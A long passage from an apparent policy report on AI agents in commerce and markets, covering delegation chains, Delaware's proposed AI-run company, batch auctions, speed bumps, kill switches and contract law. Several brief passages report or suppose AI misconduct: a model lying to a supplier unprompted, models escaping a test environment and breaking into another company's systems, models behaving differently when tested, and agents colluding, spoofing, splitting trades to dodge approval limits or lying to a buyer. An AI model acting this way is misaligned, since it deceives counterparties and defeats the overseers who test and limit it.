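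Each step was fairly reasonable. People in the trade do call freezer trucks refrigerated, and a truck at 2°C is a fair answer to a request for refrigeration. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) borrows the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. If every agent in a chain has a wide zone, small misunderstandings spread, because each agent acts as "an unthinking router rather than a responsible actor".

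The three companies could all keep careful logs and still be unable to explain the thawed cakes:

| Log | What it contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery, job 4471 | The owner's instructions and the request to the broker | The haulage company's name and the request it received |
| Broker, job B-88 | The bakery's request for frozen transport and the request to the haulage company for refrigerated transport | The figure of −18°C, and any reason for the change of wording |
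| Haulage company, job H-310 | The broker's request and the driver's acceptance | The bakery's name and the word "frozen" |

The link breaks wherever a company gives the job a new number or an agent rewrites the instruction in its own words. Someone with all three logs could match the entries by time and price, unless the broker had combined the cakes with other customers' goods. The driver has only a text message and none of the logs. A court could order the companies to produce them, but getting that order would probably cost him more than the $900.

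### Permission for one step and for several

Most online services use a standard called OAuth 2.0 to control what software may do. People use it whenever they let one app into their account on another. The user approves a list of permissions, and the app receives a *token*, a piece of data that it sends with every request. The service can then check whose account it is, which app made the request, and what the user allowed. This works well for one step, such as when the bakery's agent books a truck directly on a haulage company's website and the company can see that the bakery authorised it.

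When a chain has several steps, the two simple ways to pass on authority both lose information about who is involved. If the bakery's agent hands its token to the broker's agent, the haulage company sees the bakery's token and cannot tell that a broker is using it. If the broker's agent uses its own token, the record does not show the bakery. A 2020 extension to the standard lets a token list the earlier agents in the chain, but a service is supposed to consider only the latest one when it decides whether to allow a request, and to treat the rest as background information. Every company in the chain also has to trust the system that issued the token. A complete list of agents would still omit instructions such as keeping the cakes at −18°C.

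One remedy is to narrow the authority at each step. In 2014, researchers at Google described macaroons, tokens to which any holder can add a condition that later holders cannot remove. The bakery could add "freezer trucks only" and "no more than $1,500", and the broker could lower the limit to $1,200. A booking system that checked the conditions would reject the driver's truck before it left. The proposed AI AGENT Act would also limit sub-delegation.

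Narrowing works for conditions that a computer can check, and it mostly protects the principal. It stops the broker from overspending the bakery's money but doesn't stop the haulage company from underpaying the driver.

Signed records help the driver more. Each agent adds a digital signature to what it received and what it sent, together with a short code calculated from the previous message. Changing a message later would change the code, so nobody could replace "refrigerated" with "frozen" after the cakes had thawed without being detected. A signature proves which agent sent a message, but not that the message was true. This matters when agents choose whom to hire, and *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Sun, 2026) cites work which found that choosing sub-agents by quality fails badly when nobody can verify what they report about themselves. The records also do little for the driver unless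 he has a right to see them.

Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where whoever is responsible for the agent must either accept liability for everything further down or stop and get fresh authority from the human principal. They propose stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions, such as a financial trade, than for something like drafting an email. If the firebreak were at the broker, the broker's agent would have to ask the bakery about the temperature, or the broker would pay for the cakes. The driver would not need to reconstruct the whole chain to know whom to pursue. The broker would presumably charge more for taking this risk, and its promise would protect the driver only if it could pay.

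### Dividing responsibility by formula

Sun goes further and calculates each agent's share of responsibility. Every time an agent delegates, it transfers a *delegation degree* between 0 and 1. At 0 the next agent only gives advice, and at 1 it acts without any review. An agent's accountability weight is the share of authority that reached it, multiplied by the share it kept:

*w*<sub>*j*</sub> = α<sub>1</sub> · α<sub>2</sub> · … · α<sub>*j*</sub> · (1 − α<sub>*j*+1</sub>)

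Here α<sub>1</sub> is the degree that the first delegator transfers, α<sub>2</sub> is the degree that the next agent transfers, and so on. The last agent keeps everything that reaches it, so its weight is the product of all the degrees.

Suppose the bakery's owner transfers 0.9 to the orchestrator, which transfers 0.8 to the broker's agent, which transfers 0.5 to the haulage company's agent.

| Party | Calculation | Weight |
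|---|---|---|
| Bakery's owner | 1 − 0.9 | 0.10 |
| Bakery's orchestrator | 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) | 0.18 |
| Broker's agent | 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) | 0.36 |
| Haulage company's agent | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.36 |

Sun's paper says the agents' weights add up to 1, but those in the last three rows of the table add up to only 0.9. The formula has no weight for the first delegator, who kept 0.1 of the authority. The table includes that share, which brings the total to 1.

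The weights may help an engineer decide which agent to examine first, although Sun has not yet tested them in experiments. They measure how much discretion an agent had, not whether it used that discretion badly, so they can't determine who should pay for the cakes. The broker's agent and the haulage company's agent both get a weight of 0.36, even though the first changed "frozen" to "refrigerated" and the second did what it was asked. A court would ask what each company had promised and whether it had taken reasonable care, and might make one company pay for the whole loss.

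The companies also choose the degrees themselves. If the owner had transferred 1 instead of 0.9, his own weight would have fallen to zero, even though he would have been supervising less. It is also unclear what half of a decision means here. In Sun's definition, an intermediate degree blends the sub-agent's choice with a standard one. That makes sense for an investment portfolio, which can be split between the two choices, but not for the cakes, which have to go in one truck.

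### One party behind many accounts

The bicycle dealer with five buyer accounts misled the woman by making one opinion look like several. Suppose she thinks her bicycle is equally likely to be worth $200 or $130 to local buyers. An independent buyer has a one-in-four chance of offering $120 if it is worth $200, and a three-in-four chance if it is worth $130. After one offer of $120, she should think there is a 75% chance that the bicycle is worth $130. After four independent offers of $120, the chance is almost 99%. But if one dealer sent all four and would have done so whatever the bicycle was worth, the chance is still 50%.

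Ticket brokers used many accounts to get around purchase limits, but they needed cards, names and addresses for each. A language model can also quickly give every account its own writing style and a plausible conversation history, work that used to take a person's time.

It isn't obvious how to count agents, even when nobody is trying to deceive. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes 18 copies of Claude working alongside models from other companies. The copies could count as one agent, because they start out identical, or as 18, because each has its own tasks and memory. The number of principals usually matters more to a seller dealing with them, since 18 copies bargaining for one dealer are one buyer, while two copies bargaining for rival dealers are two. Kevin Werbach's proposed register of agents would help the seller only if she could see which agents share a principal. Even then, rival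 dealers who use the same model may get similar estimates from it, so she would learn less from their offers than from the same number of offers by people who had judged independently.

Extra accounts can also put pressure on someone who has to make a decision. Suppose an agent submits a change to a free software project and then creates five accounts that urge the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve it. The maintainer has a good defence, because he can read the code and ignore how many accounts support it. Someone selling a bicycle has no such defence, because she can learn what buyers will pay only from their offers, which the extra accounts distort.

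### Companies with nobody in them

A signed record may lead a counterparty to a company that has no money. If that company is a *limited liability company* (LLC), a common American form of business, its owners, called members, normally do not have to pay its debts. Without this protection, few people would invest in a business they did not run.

In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that an LLC could keep operating with no human members. A founder sets up the company as its only member. She signs an operating agreement (the company's internal rules) that commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides. She transfers the program and some money to the company, then resigns. Under a model law that many states follow, an LLC normally dissolves after 90 days without a member, but Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this. Where a state required a member,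 two such companies might own each other.

Other scholars doubt that courts would accept this, since legislators wrote these laws for businesses that people own. A company without people might also struggle to open a bank account, because banks normally want to know who controls a company, though it might hold cryptocurrency instead. Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, said in Government Technology that an AI agent could perhaps raise money or buy companies but probably could not start an LLC, because the process requires "human touches".

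A more optimistic argument, published in Technical.ly, is that companies run by AI would have to obey the law like any other company, and that courts could order them to pay damages. Because business partners usually demand liability insurance, an AI manager would also have a reason to learn the rules and comply. But if the company pays out its profits every month and its insurance does not cover the claim, a successful claimant may recover very little. There may also be no director to disqualify or prosecute.

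People who own a business can already leave an AI agent in charge of it. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026 as an experiment. An agent called Luna manages the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff.

### Delaware's proposed artificial intelligence company

Delaware is considering a new type of company, the artificial intelligence company (AIC), which would have exactly one member, or owner, and an AI agent as its manager. Nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered in Delaware, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, so a form of company adopted there could spread quickly. Under a draft bill from June 2026, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), an AIC could sue, be sued and carry on any lawful business except banking. At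 first, AICs would exist only in a *sandbox*, a supervised trial in which a state committee approves each company and can exempt it from particular regulations. Criminal and consumer protection laws would still apply. The sandbox would last 30 months, and each test could last up to 24 months.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* that a legal identity makes an agent's conduct traceable and gives people who suffer losses a definite party to sue. They say that if the United States doesn't offer agents such an identity, the activity will move offshore and onto anonymous systems that no court can reach. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that studied the plan, told Spotlight Delaware that agents are already making transactions without a clear party to hold accountable.

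The draft supports part of this case. The AI manager must document every action in a signed record that the state can inspect. The draft also addresses when a program "knew" about a mistake, such as the missing zero in a $20 bicycle listing. It presumes that an agent knows any fact it can derive from its abilities and training and intends the consequences an ordinary careful person would foresee, so an AIC that bought the bicycle could not easily claim that nobody had noticed the error.

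In the sandbox, though, it could not buy her bicycle. The draft allows tests only with "counterparties" and defines these as entities, which excludes individuals. The driver could deal with an AIC if he worked through his own LLC. The AIC would first have to give him its owner's name and contact details, explain that the owner is protected from liability, and tell him where to complain. But he would have to bring any lawsuit in Delaware's Court of Chancery, and a driver from Ohio is unlikely to sue there over $900.

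The people who benefit from an AIC may also be hard to trace. Within the sandbox, an AIC's member must be a Delaware entity other than an AIC. It could be an ordinary LLC, whose public filings in Delaware do not name its owners. The state would learn more from the application, including the legal history of key staff, but the draft exempts these records from public disclosure. The company would have to keep its own records for at least two years after the sandbox trial, but some claims against a dissolved AIC could come up to three years after it gave notice.

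Most of the criticism concerns the owner's protection from liability. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks this protection is too generous and that its supporters have not justified it adequately. The owner would be liable for using the AIC to commit fraud or wilfully break the law, or for allowing business that he knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. In a vending machine simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 lied to a supplier without being told to. If an AIC's agent did the same, its owner could argue that he had not used the company for fraud. The protection could then reward owners who demand high profits and avoid checking how the agent makes them.

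Otherwise, the protection depends on whether the AIC had enough capital at the time of the act. Its assets must exceed its debts plus a minimum amount, which the draft leaves to the Secretary of State. Suppose the minimum is $50,000, and an AIC has $120,000 in assets and $40,000 in debts. It also has enough cash and passes the other tests. Its agent then breaks a contract, and the AIC owes a customer $400,000. The owner is not liable for the agent's act, so the customer and the other creditors must share the $120,000.

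However, the Delaware General Assembly's draft also requires the owner to add money whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalised, and lets creditors enforce this duty. The AIC now has $440,000 in debts, so it needs more than $490,000 in assets, and the owner would have to put in over $370,000. Read literally, the draft makes the owner pay the debt that the shield is meant to protect him from, even though the shield also rules out liability "by way of contribution". A court would have to decide which clause prevails. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, notes that Ann Lipton, another law professor, also questions whether the form would protect owners as intended, and himself asks why anyone would want it to protect them that way.

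The best answer to Jenkins is that anyone can already own an ordinary LLC and let an AI agent do most of its work, with a similar liability shield, no required log and usually no minimum capital. An AIC would probably leave counterparties better off than such an LLC would. But a state could require signed records and minimum capital from anyone who uses an agent to do business, whether or not it shields owners. The reason for combining them with the shield is practical. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the lawyer who led the drafting, told Spotlight Delaware that the shield would attract companies to the trial.

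Delaware has a financial interest in attracting them. Company taxes and fees provide about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez has said that a new type of company would bring in more. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that she would help run the programme she is promoting, and that her co-author, John Nay, founded Norm Ai, the company building it. On 26 October 2026 James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, asked the governor for documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement, and warned that his investigation could lead to federal limits on state AI initiatives.

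Quinn reports that nobody had introduced the bill as of 19 November. Legislators expect to consider it in 2027, and it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house to pass.

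## Market rules that limit speed and manipulation

An exchange can restrict what a trading program does without knowing who owns it, because every order passes through the exchange's computers. The exchange can make speed less valuable, block orders that look like errors, or halt trading. Blockchains offer some similar protections, although no single company runs them.

### How a batch auction works

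The batch auctions that Budish, Cramton and Shim propose would go furthest against speed. Suppose an investor has left an order to sell 100 shares at $10.01, and news from another market raises the value of a share to $10.11. On an ordinary exchange, the first firm to reach her order buys the shares at $10.01 and makes $10. If the exchange instead holds an auction every half second, firms send sealed orders and the exchange opens them together:

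| Order for 100 shares | Arrival after the interval begins | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Investor sells | Already waiting | At least $10.01 |
| Firm A buys | 100 microseconds | Up to $10.05 |
| Firm B buys | 101 microseconds | Up to $10.08 |
| Firm C buys | 200,000 microseconds | Up to $10.10 |

Above $10.08 only Firm C wants the shares, and above $10.10 nobody does. The exchange sets the price halfway between, at $10.09. Firm C gets the shares despite arriving last, and the investor receives 8 cents a share more than she asked for. If all three firms had offered $10.10, each would have bought a third of the shares at that price. The investor could have cancelled her order at any time before the auction.

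A firm that was one microsecond faster would benefit only if the news came so late that its order made the auction and a rival's just missed it. With auctions every half second, that happens about once in 500,000 times. The average FTSE 100 share had 537 races a day, so a one-microsecond lead would decide about one race every three or four years, which is too few for any firm to build a new cable.

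But half a second is far too short to protect a person from an agent. In the cycling magazine example, the auction would have to stay open until the evening to give the bicycle's owner time to read the article. Batching also doesn't remove the advantage of better prediction, since the firm with the best estimate of a share's value can still bid most profitably. An adaptive agent could also spoof between auctions. The exchange publishes the unfilled orders after each auction, so an agent could leave large sell orders at prices where they won't trade, let others react, and withdraw them before the next one.

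### What happened when Taiwan stopped using batches

The Taiwan Stock Exchange held auctions every five seconds until 23 March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared the exchange's 100 largest companies with similar ones in South Korea to allow for the pandemic, which disrupted both markets. Adverse selection costs rose by 36%, and the gap between the best prices to buy and sell rose by 13%. The cost investors actually paid rose by only 5%, or about $1.14 for buying and later selling $10,000 of shares, compared with Taiwan's $30 tax on the same sale.

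Total costs rose less than adverse selection because the rest of the spread, which covers dealers' other costs and their profit, fell by about 11%. Dealers may have saved money because they could adjust their holdings at any moment. The study's estimated changes in these two parts of the spread roughly cancel out in money terms, so the rise in adverse selection is better established than the rise in total costs. Costs did not change for the least traded third of the shares.

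Other researchers judged the switch more favourably. Aldridge cites a 2026 study by Lee, Riccò and Wang, which found that continuous trading made small and medium-sized companies' shares easier to trade and their prices more accurate. But faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more. Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) used Hong Kong for comparison and linked continuous trading to narrower spreads and higher volume. Citadel Securities is one of the world's largest high-speed dealers, so it has a strong interest in that conclusion.

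The studies disagree partly because they used different companies and comparison markets. The slowness of Taiwan's auctions also matters because, although batches reduce sniping, they make people wait and prevent new prices from forming between auctions. Taiwan had cut the interval from 25 seconds to five between 2010 and 2014, and a study that Aldridge cites found that the market worked better overall afterwards. Proposals for batch auctions usually involve intervals of a tenth of a second to one second, which Taiwan never tried for ordinary trading.

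Taiwan still uses auctions for orders of fewer than 1,000 shares, which it introduced to attract small investors. Taiwan News reports a proposal to shorten the interval between auctions from five seconds to one, and Focus Taiwan reports that the exchange wants to make this trading more efficient. This may be the most useful real-world test yet of short batches for ordinary participants, although their orders trade in a separate market from larger ones.

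*Minimalist Market Design* (2024) points out that major exchanges elsewhere have not replaced continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. Several European venues hold auctions alongside continuous trading. But a 2019 review by the European Securities and Markets Authority found that 99.9% of orders in these auctions took their price from another market, so the auctions don't show what would happen without a continuous market to copy.

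Exchanges have a financial reason to avoid batching. They earn fees on trading volume, which rose by about 6% when Taiwan switched to continuous trading, probably because races produce extra trades. An exchange that ended the races would lose some of those fees, while most of the benefit would go to investors.

### Delays for everyone and delays for some

Some exchanges have tried a smaller change, a deliberate delay called a *speed bump*. The American exchange IEX holds incoming orders for 350 microseconds. The delay mainly protects hidden orders whose prices follow the best prices on other exchanges. IEX updates these orders without delay, so a fast trader has less chance to trade against an old price. The speed bump doesn't change which of two incoming orders gets there first, because it delays both equally.

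The German derivatives exchange Eurex delays only orders that would trade immediately against a posted price, so dealers can cancel their own prices without waiting. For options on French shares, the delay is three milliseconds, hundreds of times the margin by which firms typically won the London races. A dealer that notices a price change within three milliseconds can therefore cancel in time even if its equipment is slower than a sniper's.

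A speed bump can also give fast dealers an advantage. The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a random delay of one to three milliseconds in 2015 but exempted dealers who posted large enough orders and paid a higher fee. Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 3,000 shares and finds 1,000 at the same price on each of three exchanges, including Alpha. It sends three orders at once. The two that go elsewhere trade immediately, and an exempt dealer on Alpha sees those trades and withdraws its offer before the third order gets through. Because the delay is random, the fund can't make the orders arrive together by sending the Alpha order slightly earlier, as it could with a fixed delay.

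Researchers have measured the effects of all three. *Securing Passive Liquidity* (Le Moign, 2024) studies Eurex and summarises an earlier study of IEX. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) studies Alpha.

| Exchange | Effect on trading costs | Effect on trading |
|---|---|---|
| IEX | Spreads fell by 1.8 to 2.9 basis points | Its market share later grew |
| Eurex | Quoted spreads fell by 15.9%, but the cost investors actually paid fell by only 0.6% | Volume fell by 5.1% |
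| TSX Alpha | Total trading costs rose across Canadian exchanges | Alpha's market share fell from almost 15% to about 4%, then recovered to 8–9% within three months |

The Eurex result is weaker than the fall in quoted spreads suggests. Spreads on the rival exchange Euronext, which had no delay, also fell, by 7.2%. For options that traded only on Eurex, fast traders became less active but spreads did not improve. Competition between the two exchanges may therefore explain much of the fall in Eurex spreads. Le Moign also found signs that fast traders had moved from Eurex to Euronext, which is the easiest way to avoid a delay.

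The Canadian result is disputed too. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) calls the evidence on speed bumps mixed and cites another study of Alpha that found no direct effect on spreads. Even a well-designed delay leaves some reason to be fast, because the first order to get through still trades against any quotes the dealer hasn't cancelled. Le Moign cites an estimate that delays like Eurex's reduce investment in speed by about 20%, while delays that apply to everyone do not reduce it.

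An AI agent might also get around the delay by acting earlier. If it can predict a price change a second in advance, a three-millisecond delay will not stop it. Speed bumps protect dealers from traders who react to public news, but do very little about traders who work something out before others do.

### Halts, limits and kill switches

Other rules are meant to contain a failure after it starts, or to stop the orders that would cause one. A *circuit breaker* pauses trading when prices move too far too quickly. One paused trading for five seconds during the crash of May 2010. Batch auctions would not replace circuit breakers, because they would have to be about an hour apart to make prices much more stable, according to *From Walras' auctioneer to continuous time double auctions* (2015).

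A trading halt can worsen a sell-off if traders expect it. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes when share prices fell by 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. On 7 January the market hit both limits within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule that night. Investors probably rushed to sell before trading stopped, although many wanted to sell anyway.

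Economists call this rush the magnet effect. Brunnermeier warns that AI traders could deliberately strengthen it. They might also trigger a halt to keep rivals from trading, or build up a position to profit when the market reopens. An agent could learn by trial and error, without being instructed, that pushing a price towards the limit was profitable.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. A broker must block orders that would exceed the customer's credit limit or the broker's own capital limit, and orders whose price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. The broker must control these checks itself, even if the customer's software sends the orders.

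Knight Capital was subject to the SEC's market access rule when its software failed in 2012. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but exceeding that limit did not stop the orders. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013, in its first case under the rule. Knight's staff could not work out what was happening in time, so a limit like this works only if software enforces it.

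In May 2022 a trader at the bank Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it but let the rest through to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled. A warning had appeared on the screen, but the trader could dismiss it without reading the whole list of problems. UK regulators fined the bank almost £62 million.

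These checks suit AI agents well because they don't depend on understanding why an agent wants to trade. A $2 million limit applies whatever the agent's reason, even if nobody can explain it. But the checks mostly protect the broker and the market from enormous errors, and they wouldn't stop an agent that takes 50 cents too much from each of a million customers, because it would stay well below every limit.

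Since January 2018, the European Union has required firms to test trading algorithms before using them and again before a substantial update, and to keep the tests separate from the live market. Firms must also have a *kill function* to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Orders carry labels identifying the algorithm that made the investment decision and the one that executed the order, so an investigator can trace a suspicious pattern to a particular program within a firm.

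Learning agents complicate each of these requirements. An agent that adjusts its strategy every day may never have an update large enough to require a new test, and its label stays the same while its behaviour changes. Two firms may also rent the same AI model and give it different labels, so a supervisor could not tell from the labels that both are likely to sell on the same news.

Passing a test is also weaker evidence if a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Firms also cannot assume that a test is isolated from outside systems. Brunnermeier describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models, looking for solutions to a security test, exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out of the test environment and broke into part of the AI company Hugging Face's systems.

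He calls the kill switch partly an illusion. A bank might own shares and have sold futures to protect against a fall in their price. If someone shuts down the program halfway through closing both positions, the bank may be left with only one of them. Shutting down every AI trader would also remove the dealers who supply most of the market's prices, and there may not be enough human dealers to replace them. Switching off one faulty program is much safer, as long as other dealers keep trading.

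### Hiding and batching orders on a blockchain

In a sandwich attack on a blockchain, an attacker sees a user's order before it executes and trades just before and after it. With *private routing*, the user sends her order through a service that passes it directly to block builders, so it never enters the public queue. This stops bots that watch only the queue, but the service and the builders can still read the order, so she has to trust them not to use it or sell it.

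Attacks on private orders on Ethereum show that these orders can still leak. But to calculate one user's risk, we would need to know how many private orders escaped attack.

An *encrypted queue* hides the order from the builder as well. The user's software encrypts the order, and several key holders each have part of the key. Once the order's place in the block is fixed, they combine enough parts of the key to decrypt it. If decryption requires seven of ten key holders, any four can block trading by refusing to cooperate, and any seven can conspire to read every order early. Encryption also cannot hide a regular trading pattern, such as the purchases on Base that a bot apparently learned to predict.

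*Batch settlement* works even if everyone can see the orders. If all three trades in the earlier pool example settle at one price, the bot buys and sells at the same price and makes nothing. It could buy in one batch and sell in the next, but it would have to predict the trader's order before she sent it and risk a loss if the price fell between batches.

In some of these systems, the user states what she wants to trade and the worst price she will accept, and firms called *solvers* compete to carry out the trade. Aldridge cites a study of two large platforms in which this improved prices by an average of four to five basis points compared with trading directly with a pool, or $4 to $5 on a $10,000 trade. Most of the gain came from finding better prices for larger trades, so the figure does not measure protection from sandwich attacks. Users also need enough solvers to compete, because a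 solver without rivals can win the trade with a price only slightly better than the worst the user will accept.

Aldridge proposes hiding orders completely until they trade. In her simulation, traders did better on a venue with hidden orders than on an ordinary exchange, and better on an ordinary exchange than in batch auctions, largely because batching made urgent traders wait. She discloses that she works for a company developing such a venue. The ranking counts only the total gain to all traders, so a design could rank first and still give uninformed traders worse prices.

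### Brunnermeier's proposals for traders nobody can read

Most of these tools depend on a regulator being able to define bad behaviour in advance. Brunnermeier asks what would still work if AI traders became impossible to understand. His main proposal is to divide the market into a fast venue dominated by AI and a slow one for simple orders. If the AI traders failed, people could still trade on the slow venue, and human dealers there would keep their skills in the meantime. The slow venue would also make a kill switch more credible, because essential trading could move there.

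In normal times, the division would raise costs for customers who stayed on the fast venue. In the earlier example of a dealer, 20 of every 100 customers knew the true value of a share and the spread was $4. If 60 of the 80 uninformed customers moved to a slow venue, half of the 40 left on the fast venue would be informed, and the spread there would rise to $10. The customers who moved would pay less only if informed traders did not follow them.

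A ban on AI in the slow venue would be hard to enforce, because a person can type in whatever order an agent recommends. A long delay on every order would be easier to enforce. It would make the venue useless to anyone who profits from speed, but an agent that could predict prices an hour ahead would still have an advantage.

Brunnermeier's second proposal addresses collusion among AI traders. If they learn to hold back without communicating, a court has no emails or intentions to examine. The law could therefore base liability on the outcome and require firms to prove that they did not collude. This would cover the cautious programs in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's simulations, but someone would have to decide how much profit is too much. A firm whose program had mistakenly learned from losses to hold back might also be unable to prove its innocence.

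He also suggests using batch auctions, random clearing times and less detailed public data to make collusion harder. Programs would then struggle to see which rival had stopped colluding and punish it quickly. Less detailed data might have helped drivers in Germany in the same way. Regulators might also require firms to use different kinds of AI, since some learn to coordinate more readily than others.

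The third proposal is to require a person's approval for trades above a certain size, so that somebody is responsible for them. Too high a limit lets the agent act alone when it matters most, while too low a limit leads people to approve everything out of habit. Brunnermeier recognises a worse problem, which is that someone who cannot understand a trade will approve it blindly, however carefully she reads the request. She then takes the blame without any real control. At Citigroup, a person dismissed a warning about an order thousands of times too large, even though that error was easy to understand.

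An agent could also avoid the requirement by splitting a $1 million trade into 20 trades of $50,000. To prevent this, the limit would have to apply to the total that all of the firm's agents trade over a day or longer.

Brunnermeier proposes that companies not release an AI model, or a financial product based on one, until the supervisor has a more capable model. The supervisor's model would help most with detecting patterns across millions of orders. But few supervisors could build such a model, so they would probably have to get it from one of the companies whose products they supervise. Their staff would also have to decide whether to trust the output of a model they could not fully understand, which is the problem the proposal was meant to solve.

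Rajan points to tools that finance already uses on human traders, such as collateral and borrowing limits, and thinks policy changes need more experience and debate. His caution is reasonable for the more radical ideas, such as making firms prove they did not collude. It is less convincing for a fallback venue, which takes time to build and would be most useful in a failure nobody had experienced before.

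### Whether a marketplace could have such rules

All of these rules need a venue that can enforce them. An exchange sees every order and which member sent it, keeps the official time, and can cancel trades or expel a member. Nobody can do any of that when the dealer's agent negotiates with the woman by text message. She could wait a day to answer, but she would have to think of it herself, and she might lose the sale.

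Large online marketplaces have much of an exchange's power because they control the listings, the messages and often the payment. Their rules can make speed less valuable. Around 2000, eBay auctions ended at a fixed time, while Amazon's continued until ten minutes had passed without a new bid. The economists Alvin Roth and Axel Ockenfels found that 40% of eBay's computer auctions and 59% of its antiques auctions had a bid in the last five minutes. On Amazon, the figure was about 3% for both categories.

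A marketplace could sell the bicycle in a similar way. Suppose it keeps all offers sealed until eight in the evening, then sells to the highest bidder at the second-highest offer. The dealer bids his limit of $250 and a neighbour bids $190. The woman gets $190 instead of $165, and the agent gains nothing by replying first. The dealer's four decoy accounts don't help him either, because extra low bids cannot reduce the price. But the higher price depends on the neighbour's bid. If the dealer is the only bidder, the woman gets only the minimum she set, and the agent doesn't need to guess it because she has already revealed it.

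The same approach could help where customers' agents favour the first seller to reply, as they did in Microsoft's simulation. A marketplace could hold all replies for a minute and show them to the customer's agent in random order. It could also limit how many messages an account may send, label those written by AI, and keep a record that both sides could use in a dispute.

There are no agreed rules to limit speed and manipulation by agents that trade across many sites. Aldridge notes that open standards now let agents connect to services, pay and identify themselves, but none of them determines who gets an item when several agents want it. She proposes a method, without bargaining or a race, in which each agent reports how much its user cares about a few features, such as price and battery life. However, in a simulated sale of ten headphones, an agent could get a better result for its user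 by misreporting the user's preferences.

A marketplace may also be a poor regulator. Exchanges kept continuous trading partly because races bring in fees, and a marketplace that earns commission on each sale has a similar reason to prefer quick deals. It might use rules about agents to keep out rivals' agents and favour its own. Strict rules could drive dealers to contact sellers privately, just as fast traders apparently moved from Eurex to Euronext. An online marketplace can usually change its rules by updating its terms of use, whereas an American stock exchange must file rule changes with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can reject them.

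## How existing contract, consumer and liability law applies

Suppose the dealer who bought the bicycle for $165 finds a crack in the frame, notes it in his stock records and puts the bicycle up for sale. His AI agent, which can read the records and has instructions to sell quickly, answers buyers' messages. A student asks whether the frame is sound, the agent replies that it is in perfect condition, and she pays $400. A week later a mechanic shows her the crack. The dealer never told the agent to lie and has not read the conversation.

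The student has several possible claims, most of which don't need a special law on AI. The claims differ mainly in whether she has to prove that somebody knew the statement was false.

### Whether the agent's words bind the dealer

A dealer that sells through an AI agent cannot escape a contract by pointing out that no human agreed to it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, a program can form a contract with a person or another program even if nobody reviewed what it did. The Act also gives people some protection against their own mistakes. If a student offering $400 for a bicycle typed $4,000 and the agent gave her no chance to correct it, she could usually cancel, as long as she acted promptly and had not used the bicycle.

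Her simplest claim is for breach of warranty. In nearly every state, a seller who states a fact about goods as part of the deal promises that it is true, whether or not he believes it. If the bicycle would be worth $420 with a sound frame and is worth $60 with a cracked one, the dealer owes her $360. His best defence is probably a clause saying that the written terms are the whole agreement, which might exclude what the agent wrote in the chat.

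Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$800, including interest and fees.

The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2025), has published a *Model Law on Automated Contracting*. Under it, an automated system's action counts as the action of whoever uses the system to take such actions, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected result alone does not change this. The model law has no force until a country enacts it, and it leaves duties to disclose information to other laws.

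### Whose knowledge counts when two programs trade

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered what a program's user "knew". Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange where one of its own programs supplied most of the standing orders. On 13 April 2017 its staff changed some passwords but forgot to update that program, which then stopped placing new orders to trade ETH for bitcoin. The alert that should have reported the failure was switched off. The order book emptied over the next six days.

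Two customers had borrowed ETH from Quoine. With so few orders left, the exchange's software calculated that they might not be able to repay and bought ETH for them at the best price available. The remaining offers included some from B2C2, a trading firm. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had written a program that based its prices on other people's orders, with a fallback price of 10 bitcoins per ETH in case there were too few. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoins. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309 ETH, worth about 12 bitcoins, for 3,092 bitcoins, then worth nearly $4 million.

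The next morning Boonen emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown", and Quoine cancelled the trades. B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms said completed orders were irreversible. Quoine replied that the contracts were invalid because its customers had bought by mistake.

In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a term and the other actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened.

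Four of the five judges based their decision on what Boonen knew from when he wrote the program until the trades. The program was *deterministic*, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so it could only do what he had designed it to do. The judges asked whether he had known that only someone making a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he had set it to take advantage of such mistakes. The trial judge had found that he mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect his firm in unusual conditions, that he thought a trade at that price unlikely, and that he knew nothing about Quoine's failure.

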